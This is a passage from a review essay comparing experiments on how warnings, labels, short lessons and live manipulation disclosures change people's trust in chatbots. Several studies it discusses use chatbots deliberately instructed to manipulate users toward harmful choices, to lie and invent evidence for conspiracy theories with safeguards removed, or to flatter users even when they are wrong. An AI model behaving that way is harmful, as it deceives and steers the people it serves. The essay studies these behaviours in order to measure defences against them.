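Participants may also have guessed what answer the researchers wanted. Between 76% and 80% correctly remembered which bias the researchers had mentioned, or that they had mentioned none, so most had the warning in mind or could easily recall it. But if participants were only trying to please the researchers, the undirected warning should also have had some effect on their beliefs, since it explicitly told them not to treat ChatGPT as a final authority.

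A list in the supplement raises a smaller doubt because it describes the trust question as being about "important tasks". The full wording, about reliable information, appears for the question both before and after the warning. The narrow interval also suggests that the two questions were the same. It is consistent with a correlation of around 0.8 between the answers, which is about what one would expect when people answer an identical question twice within half an hour. If the earlier question had been about important tasks, the comparison between groups would still have been fair, but adjusting for the earlier answers would probably have helped less.

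Nobody knows how long the fall in trust lasted, because the researchers measured it within minutes of the warning and did not ask again after their closing correction. The correction may have restored most people's trust, or some may have left with a vague memory that ChatGPT was somehow political. The researchers say the main limits of their evidence are the short, one-off conversation, the American online sample and the single family of models.

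### When people notice the bias themselves

Two other experiments suggest that a chatbot's politics matter less than this experiment implies. But both gave people a chatbot that was actually slanted and left them to notice the slant themselves.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics and an imaginary city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers did not mention bias to the participants. People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own. For instance, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education funding by an average of 5.7%. Of the participants who had a biased version, 54% recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbot swayed them less than those who did not.

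A warning may still be useful. Fisher and colleagues did not choose at random who noticed the bias, and people may have noticed it only after the chatbot had made its case. The groups were also small, with about 100 people recognising the bias, so the study could easily have missed a 28% reduction in a chatbot's influence. Most participants had no settled view on the topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, so they had less to defend.

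He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. Participants first saw examples of the outlets, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and most could tell which way each chatbot leaned. In the first of two studies, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot called it true, and trust in a false headline fell by 0.78 points when the chatbot called it false. Chatbots that leaned toward the opposing political side were nearly as effective as those that leaned toward the participant's own. They did slightly worse only at getting participants to believe true headlines that were unfavorable to their own party.

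Participants rated headlines, so their ratings measure message credibility, not trust in chatbots. Both chatbots cited fact-checking sites such as Snopes where they could, which gave people a reason to accept a verdict whatever they thought of the chatbot. Every chatbot in the study was partisan, so He and colleagues compared a friendly source with a hostile one. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead compared a hostile source with one that most people had no strong opinion about.

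Politics mattered much more when people could choose their chatbot. In the second study, He and colleagues gave participants that choice, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This pattern resembles the fall in willingness to reuse ChatGPT. A chatbot's supposed politics may affect whether people consult it more than whether they believe it.

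### From a warning to a speech

DiGiuseppe and Robison told every participant in the partisan groups that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. A politician can't do that, because supporters of both parties hear the same speech. When Vance describes chatbots as progressive, he gives Republicans a reason to trust them less and may give Democrats a reason to trust them more. No group in the experiment read about a bias towards its own party, so the results can't show whether such a claim raises trust. If it does, charges like Vance's could move Republicans' and Democrats' levels of trust apart while average trust in the polls stays the same.

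It also matters who makes the charge. Participants read a neutrally worded warning in a university study and had no obvious reason to doubt it. Given how source credibility works, people should be much slower to believe the charge when it comes from a politician from the other party, as when a Democrat hears it from Vance. On the other hand, politicians repeat their claims for years, and no correction follows their speeches.

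Finally, a listener could accept everything Vance says without losing trust in chatbots in general. Vance made a possible exception for Musk, so the listener could switch from ChatGPT to Grok and report the same level of trust in chatbots in the next survey.

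## Warnings about persuasion and flattery, labels and short lessons

Most warnings about chatbots don't mention a political party. Companies, legislators and teachers mainly want people to know that a chatbot is a machine, that it makes mistakes, that it tends to agree with its users, or that someone may have instructed it to persuade them. In experiments, such warnings have usually changed trust only a little. Trust has fallen most clearly in the particular chatbot being tested, rather than in chatbots generally.

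### Why a warning might work

In psychology, "forewarning" means telling people, before they hear a message, that it is meant to persuade them. Forewarned people have time to prepare counterarguments, and some resist simply because they dislike pressure. Similarly, participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment argued more with ChatGPT after the heavy bias warning, although that warning was about politics, not an attempt to persuade.

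In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a broader idea, the persuasion knowledge model. The model holds that people learn over a lifetime how others try to influence them, and that a message means something different to them once they recognise a tactic in it. For example, a man trying on a jacket is pleased when the shop assistant tells him it suits him. When he remembers that she works on commission, the compliment starts to sound like a sales technique, even though the jacket fits just as well and she may have meant it.

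Neither idea is enough to predict what happens to trust. The man might discount that one compliment, distrust that assistant or become suspicious of all shop assistants, depending on whether he thinks he has learned something about her or about shop assistants in general. With a chatbot, these would be losses of message credibility, specific trust and general trust, respectively.

Research on a related technique, inoculation or "prebunking", gives some reason to expect general trust to survive warnings about manipulation. Inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they can recognise it later. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people more distrustful in general. They caution that most of this evidence comes from static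 media, whereas a chatbot can mix manipulation with real help in the same conversation.

### A warning about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand tested a persuasion warning in two preregistered experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants read that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that the models sometimes make "honest mistakes" but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning focused more on the models' purpose than their ability. The control group saw no warning.

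In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each person's starting position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle of the scale.

Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). That reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4), because attitudes changed little even without the warning.

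The percentage may understate how much persuasion the warning prevented. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Since the chatbot usually argued against people's starting positions, this drift looks like persuasion in both groups, and no warning would reduce it. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the change within each group does not measure persuasion alone, but the comparison between groups is still fair.

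A third group in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for. This extra detail made no detectable difference. Compared with the control group, attitudes changed by 3.5 points less with the detail and 3.2 points less without it. Perhaps the general warning was enough, or perhaps people could tell the chatbot's side as soon as it started arguing.

Orchinik and Rand also asked about general trust before the warning and again after the conversation. The warning lowered trust by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. A fall of 0.83 points is equivalent to one in 20 warned people moving down one step on the second experiment's seven-point scale. A fall of 2.35 points would be equivalent to about one in seven doing so.

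They conclude that the warning protects people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI more broadly. The data rule out a large fall in general trust, but not a small one. The trust question was about generative AI as a whole, so the experiments can't show whether people came to distrust the particular chatbot that was arguing with them.

It is still somewhat surprising that general trust held up so well, because the warning is about language models in general. One explanation is that the warning puts much of the blame on whoever writes the instructions. A reader can accept that anyone could tell a chatbot to argue one side and still assume that nobody has done this to the one on her phone.

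### Comparing the persuasion and bias warnings

The heavy bias warning lowered general trust by a statistically significant 0.10 standard deviations, while the persuasion warning had no significant effect. These results alone don't show that warnings about bias reduce trust more than warnings about persuasion, because two effects can be nearly the same size even if only one is statistically significant.

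To compare the effects directly, we need the persuasion result in standard deviations, which Orchinik and Rand do not give. A similar seven-point trust question appears in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, who report one change in trust both as 0.52 points and as 0.33 standard deviations. The standard deviation of their answers was therefore about

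0.52 / 0.33 ≈ 1.6 points.

A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of six points, so this is about 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If trust varied equally widely among Orchinik and Rand's participants, then

*d* ≈ −0.83 / 26 ≈ −0.03,

and the interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.03.

This calculation is rough because it uses a standard deviation from other people, and half of the evidence comes from an experiment that used a 0-to-100 scale from the start. But the exact standard deviation does not affect the result much. With a standard deviation of 20, the estimate would be −0.04 and the interval would reach −0.12. With 30, they would be −0.03 and −0.08.

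The estimates for the two warnings differ by 0.07, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the results do not clearly conflict. The bias warning may have lowered general trust more, or each warning may have lowered it by about 0.06.

If the difference is real, it could have several explanations. The bias warning told people that ChatGPT favoured their political opponents, which is more personal than learning that chatbots in general can be one-sided. The order of DiGiuseppe and Robison's questions may also have enlarged the effect they found, and their trust question was about "reliable information", while Orchinik and Rand describe theirs as overall trust in generative AI. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

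A single experiment that randomly assigned people to a bias warning, a persuasion warning or no warning would give a better comparison. It would need roughly 1,150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07, if people's trust before and after correlated at about 0.8, as it seems to have done in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

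A label can stay on the screen for the whole conversation, whereas people read a warning once and may forget it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that people had good reason to be cautious about. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an approving version of GPT-4o like the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

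One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw the same words plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. After the conversation, everyone rated the chatbot on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores moral and performance trust separately.

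The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Its effects were all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so the label may still have reduced trust slightly. A null result is unsurprising if people already knew they were talking to AI, since the label then gave them no new information about its ability or purpose. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI have focused on this kind of label.

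The two labels about flattery did lower specific trust. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter label and 0.16 with the longer one, and performance trust fell by 0.11 with each. People also rated the chatbot as less objective. The gap between the two kinds of trust is small enough that it could be chance, but a larger fall in moral trust would make sense. Agreeing with people when they are wrong is dishonest, or at least careless of their interests, and someone could believe a chatbot does this and still think it highly capable.

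The evidence on performance trust is weaker than it looks. The published *p*-values are 0.049 for the shorter label and 0.011 for the longer one, although the effect is −0.11 in both cases. With about 650 people in each group, an effect of that size should give a *p*-value of about 0.05, so 0.011 seems too low. The researchers had also decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15. The effect on moral trust was at least that large, but the effect on performance trust was not.

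The labels did not detectably change how much people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. This is some evidence that people did not lower their other ratings simply because they guessed what the label was for, since they would probably have lowered these ratings too.

The labels also lowered people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again for similar questions, by 0.15 standard deviations for the shorter label and 0.11 for the longer one. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the approving chatbot scored about 0.6 points higher on this question. The interval around that figure implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the labels lowered willingness by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. If this comparison across experiments is fair, the labels removed between a third and a half of the approving chatbot's advantage.

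Adding the sentence about harm did not make the label more effective. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's response quality by 0.14 standard deviations, but the shorter label did at least as well on trust and willingness to return. Neither label clearly changed what people concluded about their own conflicts.

The study doesn't show whether the labels affected general trust, because all the trust questions were about the chatbot that people had just used. Someone who reads that "this chatbot" may flatter her could decide that all chatbots may flatter her, or that she should switch to a different one. A final question about trust in chatbots in general would have shown whether the labels affected that too.

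### Labels and links on AI search results

People increasingly read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Li and Aral (2025) ran searches from the United States in late 2024 for *Human Trust in AI Search*, and Google showed an AI-written answer for 42% of them. These answers appeared more often for questions than for other searches.

Li and Aral ran an experiment in spring 2024 with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. The wording was the same for everyone. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy "this response" was, from 1 to 7. Li and Aral call the average of these ratings trust, but it measures message credibility. The figures they published for one group suggest that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points.

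To test the effect of an AI label, Li and Aral told one group that AI had written the answers and another, falsely, that it had not. People who believed the answers were not AI-written found them 0.04 points more credible. The paper bases its claim that people trust AI search less than traditional search on this difference, but the evidence is weak. Each person rated nine answers, and the main analysis seems to have treated these ratings as more independent than they were. In a second test, Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled the group assignments in their data and found that chance would produce a difference this large about 27% of the time. They acknowledge that this result did not hold up, although a fall in people's willingness to share AI answers did.

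Even a real difference of 0.04 points might not be due to the label. The group that thought the answers weren't from AI also saw them laid out like an ordinary Google extract from a website, so the layout could have made them look more credible.

The label did lower credibility for the answer about how governments fight inflation, which wrongly recommended cutting taxes and raising government spending, both remedies for deflation. Perhaps the label made readers more alert to the error. But it had no significant effect on the credibility of the answer about vaccines, which also misreported its source. With nine topics, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

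Links to sources had a clearer effect, raising credibility by 0.09 points. To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered credibility by only 0.02 points, a difference well within chance. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones. Each altered answer had only one bad link, though, and anyone who didn't click on it had little chance of spotting the problem.

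Another group saw answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. On average, highlighting lowered credibility by 0.16 points. Li and Aral report that it did so whether people saw both colours or only orange, but judging by their figures, nearly all of the fall seems to have come from the orange-only version. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than those with both colours. If each version appeared about half the time, the orange-only one lowered credibility by about 0.33 points and the two-colour one hardly at all.

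Li and Aral present the result as a sign that people trust AI less whenever it reveals uncertainty. A more encouraging reading is that people rate an answer lower when the colours give them a reason to doubt it, but not when some of it has support.

Ratings attributed to other users also affected credibility. One group saw a line stating what percentage of users had found the information helpful. The percentage was invented, picked at random from either 65 to 95 or 5 to 35. Participants rated answers with low percentages 0.21 points less credible than those with high ones. The average across both ranges was close to that of answers with no percentage, so high percentages seem to have raised credibility about as much as low ones reduced it. Credibility therefore shifted even though the answers were equally reliable.

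### Short lessons

Li and Aral's experiment also tested something like a very short lesson, in which one group first read Google's own explanation of how its AI search works, including its advantages and limitations. Reading it had no detectable effect on average, but people who had never used generative AI found the answers more credible afterward. The explanation assured readers that high-quality web results help to reduce hallucination, so it was not neutral.

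*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious lesson, a game of about 15 minutes in which players take the place of a language model during three stages of its training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. Wrong choices raise an error score on the screen. The game also covers persuasion. For example, players produce messages that encourage weight loss. In the experiment, 141 people played the game, while a control group of 133 watched a video about the history of AI.

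Fan and colleagues measured participants' trust in AI before and after the lesson, both times before they talked to a chatbot. Trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among those who played the game, and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. The game lowered trust by only 0.06 points more than the video did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Trust fell significantly both in the group that played the game and in the group that watched the video. Fan and colleagues suggest that both lessons made people think about AI's limitations, but answering a long series of questions about AI could have done the same. The experiment had no group that received no lesson, so it can't show whether the game lowered trust more than no lesson would have. It was also small enough to miss a fall as large as the one after the heavy bias warning.

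The game did raise players' ratings of their own knowledge of AI. It also lowered their odds of taking the action a persuasive chatbot promoted, such as donating money or booking a particular hotel, by 42% compared with the control group. In optional comments, 44% of players described finding information as a good use of AI, compared with 51% of the control group. This hints at lower trust for that purpose, but the researchers report no test of the difference, and people who choose to write comments may not be typical.

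A lesson can also change people's reliance on a chatbot in the wrong cases. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solve eight maths puzzles while looking at ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the pupils spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only the text's introduction.

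| | With the lesson | Without it | Difference | 95% confidence interval (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 49% | 56% | −7 points | −27 to +13 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 37% | 19% | +18 points | +2 to +33 |

The pupils who read the lesson rejected significantly more correct suggestions, but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones. The study had so few pupils, though, that it could have failed to detect a substantial reduction in these mistakes.

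Two details of the design make the result harder to interpret. The control group read an introduction that describes ChatGPT's strengths, so the groups may have differed because the introduction made those pupils more accepting, rather than because the lesson made the others more suspicious. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. If they applied this rule only to the group that received the lesson, they removed careless readers from that group alone.

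The study did not measure trust. A pupil may have rejected a suggestion because she distrusted ChatGPT, or because the lesson had encouraged her to work things out for herself. Pupils who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which they most needed to know about for the puzzles.

The most promising lesson dealt with a single decision, whether to ask ChatGPT a health question. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested a short animation and a set of images on a final sample of 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT about various health problems, some riskier than others.

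For the riskier problems, average willingness was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons lowered willingness by roughly 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, several times more than the labels and warnings changed trust. For the less risky problems, neither lesson made a detectable difference. People who had seen either lesson also reported less trust and knew more about ChatGPT.

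These lessons evidently did not just make people wary of everything. Mayer and colleagues' model of trust would predict this pattern even if trust fell by the same amount for all health questions, because a person acts only when her trust exceeds the risk. A modest loss of trust can be enough to stop her asking about chest pain but not about a mild cold. (These two problems are only illustrations.)

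However, the outcome was what participants said they intended to do. The purpose of a lesson about risky health questions is easy to guess, so some participants may have given the answer that the animation had just taught them. They might not remember it when they have a real symptom, such as chest pain in the middle of the night.

### Warnings during a conversation

People may need a warning most when a chatbot is trying to influence them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation, such as flattery or unfair promotion of one product. They tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to manipulate them at ten fixed points.

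The experiment had five groups of 30. The control group had no help. Two groups learned about the manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these had to write an example. For the other two groups, the dog barked during the conversation and asked them to reconsider. One group could dismiss this message, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

Trust in AI afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.67). This is very weak evidence that the warnings had no effect on trust. With 30 people in each group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, five times the effect of the heavy bias warning. The study also measured trust with a questionnaire on attitudes towards AI, which are not quite the same as trust.

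The dismissible warnings did change what people chose. The control group, which had no help, went along with the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could dismiss the dog's message. Half of the control group picked a more expensive hotel with worse reviews because the chatbot had praised it, but only 13% of the group with dismissible warnings did. The group that had to type a reply went along with 63% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the control group.

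Some of this may have been general wariness. The detector gave about nine correct warnings and four false alarms per person in that group, so the dog barked at almost half of the chatbot's 28 messages. People warned that often might start rejecting suggestions without considering whether each one is manipulative. They might also learn to ignore the dog, although the study was too short to show this.

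### The effects side by side

The table gives effects in standard deviations to make results from different scales easier to compare. "About" marks a rough calculation from the researchers' published figures. The largest effects are on people's willingness to ask ChatGPT risky health questions, after lessons designed to change it. The effects on general trust are small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

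| Treatment | What people rated | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bias warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | General trust | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 |
| Persuasion warning (Orchinik and Rand) | General trust | About −0.03 | About −0.09 to 0.03 |
| Training game instead of a video (Fan and colleagues) | General trust | About −0.04 | About −0.28 to 0.20 |
| Barking dog or advance lesson (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Attitude to AI | None detected | About 0.5 either way |
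| Plain AI label (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Specific trust | Under 0.08 | About 0.11 either way |
| Flattery label | Specific trust, moral | −0.18 | About −0.29 to −0.07 |
| Flattery label | Specific trust, performance | −0.11 | About −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Flattery label with harms | Specific trust, moral | −0.16 | About −0.27 to −0.05 |
| Flattery label with harms | Specific trust, performance | −0.11 | About −0.22 to 0.00 |
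| Flattery label | Willingness to reuse | −0.15 | About −0.26 to −0.04 |
| Flattery label with harms | Willingness to reuse | −0.11 | About −0.22 to 0.00 |
| AI label on search answers (Li and Aral) | Message credibility | About −0.03 | About −0.10 to 0.03 |
| Google's explanation of AI search | Message credibility | About −0.01 | About −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Links to sources | Message credibility | About 0.07 | About 0.01 to 0.14 |
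| A bad link instead of a good one | Message credibility | About −0.02 | About −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Coloured highlighting | Message credibility | About −0.13 | About −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Low instead of high user ratings | Message credibility | About −0.17 | About −0.23 to −0.11 |
| Images about health questions (Ayre and colleagues) | Willingness to ask riskier ones | About −0.4 | About −0.6 to −0.2 |
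| Animation about health questions | Willingness to ask riskier ones | About −0.7 | About −0.9 to −0.5 |

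## What a conversation does to trust, and what learning of manipulation does

A warned group can end an experiment with less trust than the control group either because its trust fell or because its trust rose by less. Suppose both groups start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and then talk to a chatbot. If the control group stays at 50 and the warned group drops to 47, the warning has reduced trust below its starting level. If the control group rises to 56 and the warned group to 53, the warning has the same three-point effect, but both groups, on average, trust chatbots more than before.

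The heavy bias warning's effect on general trust (*d* = −0.10) is consistent with either explanation, because it is a difference between groups, not a change over time. That difference is enough to judge the warning itself. But to predict whether public trust will rise or fall as people use chatbots and read warnings about them, we also need to know how a conversation affects trust.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

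The best evidence comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which covers three experiments with 2,724 people. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that 9/11 was an inside job. The researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Each person then talked with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Before and after the conversation, people answered the one-line question about trusting "AI technologies like ChatGPT".

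The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model's instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence.

| First experiment | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100) | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in general trust (1–7) | +0.51 | +0.37 |
| Strength of the chatbot's arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
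| How much new information it gave (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Average accuracy of its claims (0–100) | 70 | 79 |

Trust rose in both groups, by 0.33 and 0.23 standard deviations, which is two to three times the size of the heavy bias warning's effect. If conversations generally raise trust by a similar amount, a group could read that warning, talk to a chatbot and still be more trusting than before.

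Trust also rose more among participants whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory, although its claims were less accurate. Another AI system scored accuracy by checking each factual claim against the web. About 20% of the claims made in favour of conspiracy theories scored below 40, compared with 10% of those made against them. Participants still rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased, and rated the one promoting the theory higher on everything else in the table.

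Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot arguing against the theory had a harder time gaining trust because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, and it had to challenge that judgement. Similarly, people trust a chatbot more when it approves of what they did in a quarrel. The difference in trust appeared again in the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o (0.09 standard deviations, *p* = 0.046). In the third, the researchers told both chatbots to use only true information. The chatbots' claims were about equally accurate, at 90 and 91, but trust still rose slightly more among people who heard the case for the theory. The difference therefore doesn't seem to depend on accuracy, and hearing something new and agreeable may matter more.

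### Did the conversation cause the rise?

Every group in these experiments had a persuasive conversation. Random assignment therefore shows that arguing for a conspiracy theory raised trust more than arguing against it, but not that either conversation raised trust compared with no conversation.

Two other explanations for the rise in trust after a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory are unlikely. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, but this should not have moved average trust much, because the researchers selected participants by their beliefs about a theory and not by their trust in AI. Asking about trust twice also doesn't reliably raise it. In Fan and colleagues' experiment on the training game, trust fell by 0.37 points among people who only watched a video about the history of AI between the two questions, a change as large as the rise after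 the chatbot's argument.

But if a short video can accompany a change of that size, the conversation may not explain the whole rise. Some participants who disliked the chatbot may have quit before the second trust question, leaving a more trusting group. Others may have rated the chatbot higher out of politeness after talking to it for ten minutes. The conversation is still the most likely cause of most of the rise.

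This rise in trust may not repeat with each conversation. Participants' average age ranged from 47 to 59 across the experiments, and some had probably never had a long conversation with a chatbot. Someone who finds that a chatbot can discuss the Kennedy assassination in detail may be impressed the first time, but a person who already talks to one every day has less to discover, and her trust is unlikely to rise by half a point each time.

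### After the correction

Participants who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory then read that the chatbot might have given them false information, and answered questions to show they understood this. Next they talked to a second chatbot, which had the full text of the first conversation and instructions to rebut its false claims in detail. Belief in the theory ended 5.8 points lower than at the start in the first experiment and 3.2 points lower in the second.

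An AI could do this even though people had just learned that an AI had misled them, so many were apparently still willing to accept information from a chatbot. However, the researchers had in effect vouched for the second chatbot, and people may have found its rebuttals convincing on their merits, which would be message credibility rather than trust.

Costello and colleagues asked about belief again after the correction, but not about trust. The 0.51-point rise in trust was therefore measured before participants learned that the chatbot had instructions to mislead them. Their trust might have collapsed once they knew, or the helpful second chatbot might have restored it.

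### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measured trust after people learned that a chatbot had tried to manipulate them. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked the chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list, such as whether overworking leads to better results. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

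The 250 people in the control group saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

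Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's aim by 15.3 points out of 100 in the control group and by 3.3 points, or 78% less, in the group with disclosures. The gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3) after adjusting for differences between topics.

Specific trust was also much lower in the group that received the disclosures. That group's average rating of whether the chatbot had good intentions was 3.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 in the control group (*d* = −0.84). The gap was about as large for ratings of the chatbot as ethical (*d* = −0.85) but smaller for ratings of it as capable (*d* = −0.52). This makes sense because the disclosures were about the chatbot's purpose, and a manipulative chatbot can still be capable.

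Participants gave all these ratings before the control group learned of the manipulation, so the differences between groups are randomized effects of the disclosures. These effects are several times larger than the effect of the flattery labels on moral trust, which was 0.18 standard deviations at most. The flattery labels contained only a general warning that a chatbot "may" agree with people when they are wrong, while DISARM pointed to particular sentences in participants' own conversations. Some of the difference may also come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers expected.

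DISARM also had unusually direct access to the chatbot's tactics, because the chatbot had to choose one before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. When the researchers had another language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance. A version that worked on ordinary chatbots would presumably raise many false alarms, and nobody has tested how those would affect trust.

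### General trust before and after

After participants had rated the chatbot and its advice, the researchers told both groups that it had instructions to manipulate them and revealed its hidden aim. Participants answered four questions about AI assistants in general at the start of the study and again only after this disclosure.

| Statement about AI assistants in general (1–7) | Control group | Group with disclosures | Difference between the changes (*d*) | *p*, corrected for four tests |
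|---|---|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 | −0.32 | 0.002 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 | −0.08 | 1.00 |

General trust fell in both groups, although the control group's small drop on "best interests" could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that exposure to a manipulative chatbot lowered general trust whether or not people saw the disclosures.

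That conclusion goes too far, because the control group's trust could have fallen due to the conversation, what the researchers said afterwards, or anything else that happened in the half-hour between the two sets of questions. The conspiracy experiments suggest the conversation is an unlikely cause, since people whom a chatbot had misled without their knowledge trusted AI more afterwards. The control group's trust may well have risen during the conversation, then dropped by more than the table shows once participants learned the truth. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask the general questions after the conversation too, before telling participants the truth.

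Random assignment supports only the comparison between the two groups. Of the four differences, only the one on "best interests" is clearly not due to chance, so the disclosures lowered that part of general trust. This drop, like the one in ratings of the chatbot itself, is mostly about purpose.

Everyone had learned of the manipulation by the time they answered, so this result compares people who found out during the conversation, with examples, to people who found out at the end. If finding out at the end also lowered trust in the control group, the full effect of learning about the manipulation is more negative than −0.32.

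The −0.32 is also not directly comparable with the effects of warnings. It divides the difference by the spread of people's *changes*, whereas the −0.10 for the heavy bias warning divides by the spread of their answers. In points, the difference on "best interests" is

(4.18 − 4.61) − (4.54 − 4.60) = −0.43 + 0.06 = −0.37.

The distribution of answers at the start of the study implies a standard deviation of about 1.48 points, so on the same basis as the warnings

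*d* ≈ −0.37 / 1.48 ≈ −0.25.

The same calculation for all four questions gives an average of about −0.12, close to the effect of the heavy bias warning. People could cite the first figure as evidence that disclosures do a lot of damage to general trust, or this average as evidence that they don't. The average is closer to what a single broad question would have measured, but it doesn't show that most of the effect concerned one belief.

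### Debriefing as a treatment

Researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them afterwards, and usually do so after the last question so that it can't affect the results. In the DISARM study, the disclosure came before the general trust questions, and it was how the control group first learned of the deception.

The effect of revealing the hidden aim shows most clearly in people's ratings of the chatbot's advice, because the researchers collected these immediately before and after the reveal. In the control group, the average accuracy rating fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and people's intention to act on at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63. The study had no comparison group that wasn't told about the aim, but very little else happened between the two sets of answers.

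Learning the truth late didn't bring the control group's ratings level with those of people who had seen the disclosures. The people who had seen them now rated the accuracy of the advice at 3.15 and their intention to act on it at 2.81. By then, the control group had taken the advice as sincere for at least seven messages and may have come to agree with some of it.

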